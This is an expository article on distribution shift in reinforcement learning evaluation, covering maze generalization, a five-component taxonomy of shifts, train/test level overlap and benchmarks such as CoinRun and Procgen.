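# Distribution shift in the evaluation of reinforcement learning, and the difference between transient and continual learning

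## Agents, training and testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models. Distribution shift is a difference between the process that generated the agent's earlier experience and the process it now faces. An agent can do well before such a shift and badly after it, and the usual tests do not always reveal this.

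*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to find the goal in mazes on a 15×15 grid, then tested them, without further training, on mazes not used in training. Agents trained with the paper's best method reached the goal in 93% of attempts at one unfamiliar labyrinth and averaged 66% over twelve small layouts, but they succeeded only 27% of the time in 51×51 mazes and 10% at 100×100. Other agents, trained on randomly generated mazes with no method for picking instructive ones, averaged 41% on the small layouts, 2% at 51×51 and 0% at 100×100. They solved two of the small layouts 73% and 74% of the time, so a test on those two alone would have made them look fairly competent.

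Part of the drop is probably due to the greater difficulty of the larger mazes. A 51×51 maze has more than eleven times as many squares as a 15×15 one, and an attempt at it can last over 5,000 steps, whereas training attempts stopped at 250. The small layouts were also not new samples from the generator that made the training mazes. Results for nominally the same method vary widely too. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, reported 53% at 51×51 for a method that reached 20% when Cho and colleagues reran it with half as many parallel copies collecting experience.

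Some systems succeed on mazes bigger than those they trained on. The successful agents of Parker-Holder and colleagues roughly followed the left-hand rule (walking with the left hand always on the wall), which works in a connected, loop-free maze of any size. The network in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) trained on 30×30 mazes and solved 81% of 90×90 mazes and 47% of 120×120 mazes. It is not a reinforcement learning agent, though. It receives the maze as a graph, and its designers allowed it 2,048 steps of computation.

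Anyone designing such a test has to decide whether the test tasks should differ from the training tasks only in the particular maze, or also in its size or even the rules of movement. They also have to decide whether the agent should keep learning during the test, since an agent that fails its first 51×51 maze might solve its fiftieth if it could learn from the forty-nine before it.

### States, actions and returns

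The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In a maze, this includes the walls, the goal, and the agent's position and direction. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. In the mazes of Cho and colleagues, it is a 5×5 patch of squares plus the agent's direction, so most of the maze is out of sight at any moment. The actions that matter are turning left, turning right and moving forward. The reward is $1 - T/250$ if the agent reaches the goal at step $T$, and zero if it runs out of time. Researchers call a single instance of a task, such as one maze, a level.

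The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$M = \langle S, A, p, r, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ gives the expected reward. The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

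A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. What the policy should maximize is the expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Cho and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.995. An agent that reaches the goal in 50 steps receives a reward of 0.8, which gives a discounted return of about 0.63 from the starting square. An agent that takes 200 steps receives a reward of 0.2, for a return of about 0.07. Training therefore favours short routes quite strongly. When the agent observes only part of the state, a policy that uses only the latest observation may keep returning to the same squares. The usual remedy is a policy that takes the history of observations and actions as input.

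### Data that depend on the agent

In ordinary supervised learning, a network learns from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, which are usually assumed to be random draws from one fixed distribution. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph the network sees next, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect the data it learns from. If an agent in a maze turns left at the first junction, it collects experience of the left-hand corridor and none of the right-hand one. If the short route is on the right, the agent will learn nothing about it until it tries that turn, which is why reinforcement learning algorithms include some exploration.

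Each update to an agent's policy changes the data it collects next. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this loop for agents that learn a value for each action: past data shape the estimated values, the values guide a new policy, and the agent then visits a different mix of states. The agent's experience therefore drifts throughout training even when the environment does not change. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this drift as a change in the environment. The distinction is useful because without it, every agent that learned anything would count as having experienced an environmental shift.

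Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past experience without acting, does not remove the problem of distribution shift. The learned policy may prefer actions that the log hardly covers, and the value estimates for those actions rest on very little data.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It fits the scheme above with little adjustment. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities that the network computes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a maze presented as text. The input lists the squares row by row, with one symbol each for wall, path, start and goal, and the model writes out its moves. For one 7×7 maze, the answer is three moves right, four moves down and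 a symbol for "done".

Training repeats a short cycle. The model samples several answers to the same prompt. A checker, in this case a program that follows the moves through the maze, gives 1 to an answer that reaches the goal and 0 to one that does not. An optimizer then changes the network's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, so that successful answers become more probable. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each answer competes with the others to the same prompt. Without its scaling and clipping terms, the direction of the update is

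$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i-\bar r\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the $i$-th of $N$ answers, $r_i$ its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward of the group and $\theta$ the weights. Suppose that 32 answers out of 128 solve the maze. The average is then 0.25, so each success pushes the weights with a strength of 0.75 and each failure with −0.25. If no answer solves it, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from that maze.

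The method needs a great many attempts. In *SERA* (2026), a model of about 3.9 million parameters, tiny by current standards, was trained for 3,000 steps. Each batch had 256 mazes with 128 answers to each, or nearly 33,000 attempts.

A model that never succeeds gets no signal from reinforcement learning, so researchers often begin with supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on answers already written by a person or program, and the optimizer raises the probability of each written token given the ones before it. The model in *F-GRPO* (2026) first trained for 1,500 steps on correct routes through 17×17 mazes, long enough to learn the output format and solve some of the mazes. It then trained with reinforcement learning on its own sampled answers.

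In supervised fine-tuning, a written answer specifies every move, while in reinforcement learning the checker judges only the whole route. But supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on other people's routes, so a model that takes a wrong turn may end up in a position that no written answer passes through. Reinforcement learning trains on such positions because the model gets itself into them. In one respect, the reinforcement learning in *SERA* is closer to supervised learning than maze-walking is, because the list of mazes stayed fixed and only the answers depended on the model.

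*Wan-R1* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar tasks, using a model that generates video of a path through a maze. After training only on easy mazes, the version with reinforcement learning did better on medium and hard mazes than the version with supervised fine-tuning. On three-dimensional mazes with unfamiliar surface textures, it exactly matched the correct path 79.2% of the time, against 50% or less for the supervised version. These results favor reinforcement learning on one family of tasks, but they do not show how either method fares on language or code.

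### Training levels and test levels

For a long time, reinforcement learning researchers did not separate training from testing. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* objected that they still tested agents in the environments used for training, which is "like testing on your training set". The company built CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, and trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. On new levels from the same generator, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels scored much lower than on their training levels. This difference, the training score minus the test score, is called the generalization gap, and some of it remained even at 16,000 levels. Mazes proved harder still. The accompanying 2018 paper of the same title describes mazes with sides of 3 to 25 squares, in which agents showed a sizeable gap after training on 20,000 levels.

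Agents performed worse on the new levels even though the mazes were no larger at test time. These levels were in-distribution because the generator drew them in the same way as the training levels. An out-of-distribution test, with levels drawn in some other way, adds a further difficulty.

Both kinds of test can be zero-shot. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the term for a test in which the agent may not train on the test levels or receive any data from them beforehand. Their example is Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, where the standard procedure is to train agents on 200 levels and then test them on the full range. The zero-shot condition does not specify how much the test levels should differ from the training levels, and many researchers make that choice by default. The held-out set in *SERA*,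 for example, has 400 mazes, all 17×17, like the 7,424 training mazes. A model could do well on all 400 and still have no method that works on 19×19 mazes. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) raises a similar doubt about language models in general, suggesting that near-perfect scores on the usual benchmarks may not be enough to judge generalization.

### Weights and context

An agent's behaviour depends on its weights and on what is currently in its input or memory. Training changes the weights, and the change affects every later task. New information in the input can alter behaviour at once without changing the weights, but the effect normally ends when the information is gone.

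The prompt can have a large effect. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave 5×5 mazes, written out as text, to the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It solved almost none with a plain prompt, but 78% when instructed to reason step by step before answering. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) collected corrections to a model's mistakes on 10×10 mazes, put them in the prompt, and found that they also helped on 15×15 mazes.

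Agents with a recurrent network have another kind of memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and carries forward. *RL²* (2016) describes agents that trained on small mazes, with two attempts at each, and then faced larger ones. Their second attempt was markedly shorter than their first because they kept the memory from the first. In the larger mazes, a smaller share of the attempts improved, and the success rate fell slightly over further attempts. The agent in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) also kept its memory after reaching the goal, and its path through a new 10×10 maze grew shorter over repeated attempts.

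In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes from the input or memory while the weights stay fixed. It is hard to classify under the zero-shot rule. Kirk and colleagues allow a policy to use its history, so an agent may remember a dead end and avoid it later in the same attempt. But a practice run in the test maze produces data from a test level, and they exclude many methods that depend on such data.

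Transient learning is confined to a training phase, after which the weights stay fixed. Continual learning goes on for as long as the agent acts. By these definitions an *RL²* agent is a transient learner, although it improves from one attempt to the next, and the two camps disagree partly over how much that kind of improvement can achieve. The maze agents of Cho and colleagues were also transient learners. After each training run they made a hundred attempts at the large mazes without any change to their weights.

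## What distribution shift means for an agent

Researchers often use "distribution shift" to mean a mismatch between two sets of data, such as the experience an agent trained on and the experience it collects later. Such a mismatch is fairly easy to measure, but it does not show whether the environment has changed or only the agent's behavior. Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term for a change in the mechanisms that generate the data.

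### Mismatches in the data

A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt at a task: the starting state, the first action, the state it led to, and so on to the end. Under a policy $\pi$, in an environment with transition probabilities $p$, a trajectory $\tau$ has probability

$$p^{\pi}(\tau)=\mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, study agents that learn offline, partly from a log of past experience and partly from practice inside a learned model of the environment. The training data therefore come from some other policy $\pi_c$ and, in the practice runs, from the model's transition probabilities $q$. For Luo and colleagues, distribution shift is the ratio between a trajectory's probability in the training data and its probability when the new policy acts in the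 real environment:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{q_t}{p_t}\;\times\;\prod_t\frac{b_t}{n_t}$$

Here $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the learned model and the real environment give to the next state at step $t$, while $b_t$ and $n_t$ are the probabilities that the old policy $\pi_c$ and the new policy $\pi$ give to the action. The first product is called model bias and the second policy shift. Either can differ from 1 even if the environment stays the same. If the log comes from an agent that turned right at 10% of junctions and the new one turns right at 90% of them, three right turns contribute a factor of $(0.1/0.9)^3$, or 1/729, to the policy shift. Model bias comes from errors in the learned model and compounds in the same way. If the model gives each correct next state 99% of its true probability, a 250-step trajectory appears in the practice runs at about 8% of its true frequency.

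A related definition compares how often each state and action occurs, without regard to their order. The visitation distribution of a policy is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\Big]$$

which is the share of its time, discounted like the rewards, that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. By this measure, successful learning is itself a cause of distribution shift. Wibowo and colleagues regard the mismatch as a gap in the coverage of the data, which gives no direct evidence that the environment has changed.

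Distribution shift can also occur between a stored dataset and live experience. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using a log of middling runs. They then continued training it on only its own new experience, and its average return fell from about 4500 to below 3000. The environment had not changed, but the agent had reached states and actions that the log hardly covered. Its value estimates there were poor, and updates based on them damaged a working policy. Mixing old and new data at random prevented the collapse but made learning slow. Lee and colleagues also point out that the mismatch can be especially severe when offline training has gone well, since an agent trained only on random movements may learn to run and so reach states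 unlike those in its data.

A mismatch that arises from ordinary learning can do as much harm as a change in the environment, but the two need different remedies. More data from the same environment would fill a gap in coverage. After the environment changes, however, the old data may be wrong, and collecting more data like it would not help.

### The five components

Wibowo and colleagues start from a single step of interaction. The environment is in state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, the environment moves to state $s'$, and a reward $r$ follows. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of these five variables into

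$$p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,o,a)\,p(r\mid s,o,a,s')$$

Two assumptions simplify this. Once the state and the action are known, the observation adds nothing to the prediction of the next state, since a blurred camera does not move the walls. For the same reason it adds nothing to the prediction of the reward. What remains is

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

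Each factor has its own generating function, the rule or device that produces that part of the experience. A distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution for the same policy weights differs before and after some point. This can happen only if at least one generating function changes.

| Component | Factor | A change of this kind in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | $p(s_0)$ | The agent starts in another corner, or the walls stand elsewhere |
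| Observation mechanism | $p(o\mid s)$ | The agent's view of nearby squares is mirrored |
| Policy implementation | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | Cheaper hardware rounds the network's outputs, and some actions come out differently |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | A step forward sometimes slides two squares |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | Reaching the goal earns less |

The state appears in the table only as $p(s_0)$, its distribution at the start of an attempt. Every later state depends on the transition dynamics and the agent's earlier actions, so a change in which later states the agent visits must result from some other change. The scheme therefore excludes the junction example above, where the new agent sees more of the right-hand corridors only because its weights have changed.

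The action factor needs similar care because learning constantly changes it. Wibowo and colleagues separate the weights $\theta$, which learning may alter freely, from the conditions under which a machine turns those weights into actions. Only a change in those conditions, such as lower numerical precision or different hardware, counts as a shift in the policy component.

Movement in the world is not by itself a shift. If obstacles advance one square per step under a fixed rule, the agent's observations change while the function that generates them stays the same. A shift occurs if the obstacles start to move at random or two squares at a time. Likewise, sensor noise is not a shift if its level has always been the same.

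The earlier *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) makes finer distinctions. It describes the sensors, the motors, the dynamics and the starting state each by a set of fixed parameters and a separate noise level. A different camera changes the sensor's parameters and a worn motor changes the motor's, while random errors are new at every time step. In the five-component scheme, a different camera and a noisier camera both change $p(o\mid s)$, although an agent might cope with them quite differently.

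Wibowo and colleagues want researchers to state which component changes and when it changes, and they call the timing the interaction regime. In the out-of-distribution regime, the change happens between training and test. In the non-stationary regime, it happens during interaction, while the agent is still learning. The combined regime includes both. One example is a rotary pendulum study in which researchers repeatedly adjusted the simulator to match real measurements between rounds of training, then tested the finished policies on the real pendulum without further learning. Wibowo and colleagues class the maze agents of *RL²* as out-of-distribution, even though those agents improve from one attempt to the next, because the change came between training and test and the weights stayed fixed afterwards.

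### A shift that the observations do not show

Several generating functions can change at once, and the agent's observations may still look exactly as they did before. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a space with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and a camera shows it which side it is on. If the two probabilities are swapped and the camera image is mirrored, the camera still shows the agent starting on the left with probability 0.7.

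| True side | Side shown by the camera | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 0 |

The probabilities in the rows where the camera shows "left" add up to 0.7 both before and after the change, so someone who monitored only the camera's output at the start of each attempt would find no difference. But the joint distribution of states and observations differs in every row, so by the definition above, both the initial-state distribution and the observation mechanism have shifted.

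The effect on performance can be large. Suppose the goal is to finish on the right, and the agent has learned to step right when the camera shows "left" and otherwise to stay put. This always works before the change. Afterwards, the 70% of attempts that start on the right still succeed, because the camera shows "left" and the agent steps against the right boundary and stays there. The other 30% start on the left, but the camera shows "right", so the agent does not move and fails.

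An agent's own movement can reveal the change. If the agent steps to the right and the picture moves left, it has evidence that something is wrong. In general, though, working out from altered data which component changed is an unsolved problem, and Wibowo and colleagues leave it to future work. Their scheme suits experiments, where the researcher made the change and knows what it was.

They also show that changes cannot cancel out in the full joint distribution. If the agent starts on the left less often, a new camera can alter how the left side looks but not how often the agent is there. A change shifts the joint distribution only if it affects situations that actually occur. If the floor of a corridor becomes slippery, the distribution shifts for an agent whose policy uses the corridor, but not for one that never enters it.

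### Why robustness to one change does not carry over

Wibowo and colleagues sorted published benchmark results by which component had changed, to see how much the component matters. One set of results came from *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), in which Gu, Shi and colleagues trained HalfCheetah runners with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then added random noise to the trained agents' observations or actions. Without noise, the return was 5751. Observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut it to 901, a loss of 84%, while action noise with the same standard deviation cut it to 3790, a loss of 34%. At 0.15, the returns were 616 with observation noise and 3072 with action noise.

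Noise of 0.10 means something different for observations than for actions, so these results might suggest, but do not establish, that the policy is more sensitive to noise in its observations. HalfCheetah's observations include joint angles in radians, so noise of 0.10 is an error of about six degrees. Its actions are motor commands on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.10 is a twentieth of the range. If the simulator had reported angles in degrees, noise of 0.10 on an angle would have been a physical error 57 times smaller. The network may also amplify an error in the observations, while the robot's heavy body probably smooths out some of the error in a motor command.

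The formal definition covers only whether two distributions differ, not by how much, so a slightly noisy sensor counts as different from a perfect one just as a very noisy sensor does. To compare the two components fairly, a researcher would have to choose a common measure, such as how far each kind of noise displaces the runner after one step, and set the noise levels so that both have the same effect on that measure.

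Gu and colleagues also tested agents that had trained with the noise. Returns still fell as the noise increased, but they fell further when agents encountered the noise only at test time. When the noise is the same in training and testing, the task is harder but there is no shift between the two. A low score under noise can therefore come from the difficulty of acting with bad sensors, from not having trained with the noise, or from both. Comparing the score with that of agents trained under the noise helps separate these causes.

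Agents trained with reward noise of 0.10 scored 6812 when tested without it, 18% above the baseline. This result compares agents that were trained differently, so it does not show how an agent responds when the reward changes after training. A frozen policy that does not receive the reward as an input would behave the same way if the reward changed, although its score might be very different.

Rankings of methods are better evidence, because all the methods face the same change and nobody has to decide how large it is. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained agents to control a simulated robot hand from camera images in the Adroit environment, on tasks involving a door, a hammer and a pen. They then tested the agents, without further training, with new colours and textures, with moving backgrounds and lights, and with the camera in a different position. In Wibowo and colleagues'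 scheme, a colour that stays fixed during an attempt belongs to the initial state, a moving light to the transition dynamics, and the camera's position to the observation mechanism.

| Method | Success in training (%) | Hard colour change (%) | Hard camera change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 13 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 51 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 10 |
| CURL | 86 | 1 | 23 |
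| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 22 |

The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published graphs. PIE-G ranked first under new colours but only fourth when the camera moved, while SGQN rose from third to first. VRL3 had the highest training score and failed completely under new colours, but it beat PIE-G when the camera moved. With moving backgrounds and lights, PIE-G again beat SGQN, 56% to 32% at the hard setting.

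The methods' designs may explain this. PIE-G starts from a network trained on a large collection of photographs, which probably helps it to recognize a hammer of another colour. SGQN learns which parts of the image matter for its decisions and pays less attention to the rest. Yuan and colleagues credit this with giving the agent a better grasp of the shapes and relative positions of objects. The agent needs that when the viewpoint changes, because it has to locate the hammer as well as recognize it.

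A policy that follows the left-hand rule in mazes, for example, is extremely robust to one kind of change in the initial state, the size of the maze. But if its view is mirrored, it will turn left into a wall because the opening is on the right. Tests on large mazes would not have revealed this failure, since the camera was the same in all of them.

Even two changes to the same component can have very different effects. Yuan and colleagues also trained agents to drive on highways in the simulator CARLA and tested them in new weather and on new kinds of road, such as tunnels and roundabouts. Wibowo and colleagues count both as initial-state changes. A method called SRM lost about 3% of its return under the mildest weather change and 86% on the new roads. Another method, SVEA, did slightly better in that weather than in training but lost 96% on the new roads. Calling either method robust to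 initial-state shift would therefore be accurate for the mild weather but not for the new roads.

DrQ had the smallest relative loss on the new roads, 58%, and also the highest return there. But its return in training was only 38, compared with about 90 for most of the other methods, so it had less return to lose. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had settled into much the same mixture of actions whatever the camera showed, which would explain part of its apparent robustness.

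These comparisons use average scores, and Wibowo and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. However, the reversals on Adroit are large. In their own gridworld experiments, where the change came while the agents were learning, the ranking of methods also depended on which component changed. They conclude that anyone claiming robustness should name the regime, the component and the particular changes tested. Few studies test enough kinds of change to support a broader claim. None of the eleven experimental protocols that they classified as illustrations changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

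### Levels as draws from a distribution

The five-component scheme describes what can change. A benchmark designer must also specify which levels an agent trains on and which it is tested on. Kirk and colleagues do this with a contextual Markov decision process, a collection of decision processes that share a set of actions. Each level has a context $c$, which may be a random seed, an ID number or a list of settings such as the size of a maze. The environment draws $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each attempt and keeps it fixed until the end.

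The context counts as part of the state. If $x$ stands for the rest of the state, such as the agent's position, the starting distribution is

$$p(s_0)=p(x_0,c)=p(c)\,p(x_0\mid c)$$

The environment picks the maze, then puts the agent in it. The agent may or may not observe the context. A policy trains on levels drawn from $p_{\text{train}}(c)$, and its test score is its expected return averaged over levels drawn from $p_{\text{test}}(c)$.

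The training and test distributions can be the same. *Explore-Go* (2024), for example, draws its training and test tasks from a single distribution. The levels may still differ, and *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes testing on levels held out from training as typical. The training and test sets can therefore share no levels even though the same generator made them all. An agent that has memorized its training levels will fail on the new ones, but Zhao and colleagues treat this as overfitting and distinguish it from domain shift, in which the distribution of environments itself changes.

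The distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests can be blurry. Kirk and colleagues describe Procgen's training and test levels as two context distributions, one uniform over the 200 training seeds and the other over all seeds. Taken literally, this is a distribution shift. The test still counts as in-distribution because the 200 seeds were sampled at random from the full range, so any systematic difference between training and test levels is due to chance.

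Distributions may also differ and still overlap. Suppose an agent trains on mazes with sides of 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 squares, in equal numbers, and the test uses sides of 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 and 21. Half of the test mazes have a size that occurred in training. If the test used only sides of 17 and above, the two distributions would not overlap in size.

Overlap is the share of test levels whose difficulty, or other chosen property, also occurs in training. If $g(c)$ is the property and $G_{\text{train}}$ is the set of values that it takes in training, then

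$$\text{overlap}_g=\Pr_{c\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[\,g(c)\in G_{\text{train}}\,\big]$$

The overlap depends on the property in the subscript. For the held-out mazes in *SERA*, it is 0 if the property is the exact layout and 1 if it is the size. A statement that test levels "do not overlap" with training levels is therefore incomplete without the property being compared.

The training and test distributions can differ even when their overlap is 1. For example, an agent trained on a mixture that is nine-tenths small mazes and one-tenth large ones might solve 90% of the small mazes and 30% of the large ones. Its average on that mixture is 84%. On a test that is nine-tenths large mazes, its average is 36%, although its success rate on each size is unchanged. The average falls because the test contains more large mazes, not because the agent fails to generalize.

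Anyone who knew the scores by size could have predicted the fall from

$$\text{test score}=\sum_k p_{\text{test}}(k)\times(\text{score on levels of size } k)$$

provided that small and large mazes are otherwise made in the same way as before. When the overlap is 0, the prediction is impossible, because none of the test sizes has a score from the training distribution. The only ways to get one are to run the test or to assume that performance continues along some trend.

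Training and test levels can overlap in each property without overlapping in how those properties are combined. An agent might train on small mazes with many dead ends and large mazes with few, then be tested on large mazes with many. The overlap is 1 for each property, because both values occurred in training, but 0 for the pair. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. They call a test extrapolation when it goes beyond the range covered in training, as with mazes larger than any the agent trained on.

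Making these distinctions requires control over the levels. Random seeds have no useful order, so seed 4,000 is no more likely to produce a hard level than seed 12. If an environment lets the designer control only the seed, the designer can hold some seeds back but cannot choose larger mazes or fewer dead ends. To split levels by difficulty, the designer has to set difficulty in the generator or measure it afterwards, for instance by the length of the shortest route.

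### Where a difficulty split belongs

A difficulty split trains and tests the agent on levels of different difficulty, with no overlap. This changes $p(c)$ and hence the initial-state distribution. Wibowo and colleagues classify changed maze layouts as this kind of shift, including the step in *RL²* from 5×5 mazes to 9×9 ones. The regime is out-of-distribution when the agent's weights stay fixed during the test, but it would be non-stationary if the mazes grew while the agent was still learning.

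For a language model, the initial state is the prompt. Testing on harder mathematics problems changes the distribution of prompts, but the model still adds each token to the end of the text and the checker still compares the answer with the correct one. A good score would be evidence of robustness to harder prompts, but it would not show how the model behaves when a checker has errors or a tool returns something unexpected.

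A difficulty split can also change other components by accident. In Cho and colleagues' mazes, the training reward depended on the time limit, which was much longer for the large test mazes. If a designer rescales the reward for the longer limit, a 200-step route earns more than it did in training, so the reward mechanism has changed along with the maze. Reporting the success rate instead of the reward avoids this problem.

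The classification also depends on what the researcher counts as part of the state. If a maze's state were only the agent's position, a new layout would change what happens when the agent steps forward from a given square, so a difficulty split would be a change in transition dynamics. It falls under the initial state because the walls are part of the state. In the formalism of Kirk and colleagues, the context can set a surface's friction as well as a level's layout, so a test on a more slippery floor is another change in $p(c)$. Wibowo and colleagues class changed friction under transition dynamics. They also put action noise there, because they let $a$ stand for the action before the noise, while Gu and colleagues put disrupted actions in a separate category.

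## The case for testing on new tasks from the training distribution

The simplest way to test an agent on unfamiliar levels is to draw new ones from the generator that made the training levels. Defenders of this test argue that it exposes memorization, that its result has a clear statistical meaning, and that it does not penalize an agent for lacking skills it had no chance to learn in training. They do not claim that it covers every change an agent might face.

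### Scoring agents on their training levels

Memorization was easy to miss while researchers scored agents on the same levels they had trained them on. For years the main testbed was a collection of Atari games, which always responded the same way to the same sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines a program called the Brute, which exploited this by recording sequences of play and repeating those that had scored well. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for the deep learning agent DQN, although DQN scored much higher in Beam Rider. An earlier comparison had put the Brute ahead of the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The Brute failed once researchers introduced small random disturbances.

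Such disturbances did not fully solve the problem, because an agent could still meet almost the same situations repeatedly. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) imitated the Atari arrangement in games with generated levels. Their agents always started on the same first level, moved to the next when they finished one, and returned to the first after a failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then tested them on randomly chosen levels, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

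Models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions score above 90% on the standard LIBERO test, but *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that their success rate fell to 0.0% after changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Some of those changes may have gone beyond anything the training covered, so the drop alone does not prove memorization. However, the models also kept grasping after the experimenters replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and garbled instructions did not change their outputs, which is stronger evidence of memorization.

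### CoinRun and Procgen

In CoinRun, which OpenAI released in 2018, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels it solves. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on fixed sets of levels and one that received a new level at every attempt, about two million in all. OpenAI trained each agent for 256 million steps, tested it over 10,000 attempts, and repeated the experiment five times with freshly generated training sets. It used both a basic three-layer image network and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

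| Training levels | Basic network, training levels (%) | Basic network, new levels (%) | Deeper network, training levels (%) | Deeper network, new levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Ranking the agents with the basic network by their scores on the training levels would have put them in almost the reverse of their order on new levels. The agent trained on 100 levels had the highest training score and the lowest score on new levels.

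With 100 training levels, the two networks did equally poorly on new levels, but with 500, the deeper network scored ten points higher. OpenAI proposed a fixed set of 500 levels as a benchmark and, in its announcement of *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, encouraged other researchers to train on them. Its own agents still struggled when trained on so few levels, so the benchmark left room for improvement.

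OpenAI used this set to test regularization techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They were standard in supervised learning but less common in reinforcement learning, presumably because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. Several of them helped on new CoinRun levels. A penalty on large weights narrowed the gap between training and test scores more than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Scores also rose when the researchers covered random rectangles of the image with random colours, or added batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining several techniques was only slightly better than using one. The largest gain came from making the agent's actions more random during training, but those runs were twice as long as the ones with a weight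 penalty, so the comparison is not quite even.

In 2019 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels per game. In almost every game, agents overfitted badly to small sets, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training levels and new ones. In the mazes of the CoinRun study, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92% of those levels and 68% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000 levels. In many Procgen games, training scores also rose as the training set grew past a certain size, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set works as a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

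Training on that many levels takes a lot of computation, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 levels and 25 million steps at the easy one. Researchers still use the easy version. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes training on seeds 0 to 199 and testing on seeds from 200 upwards.

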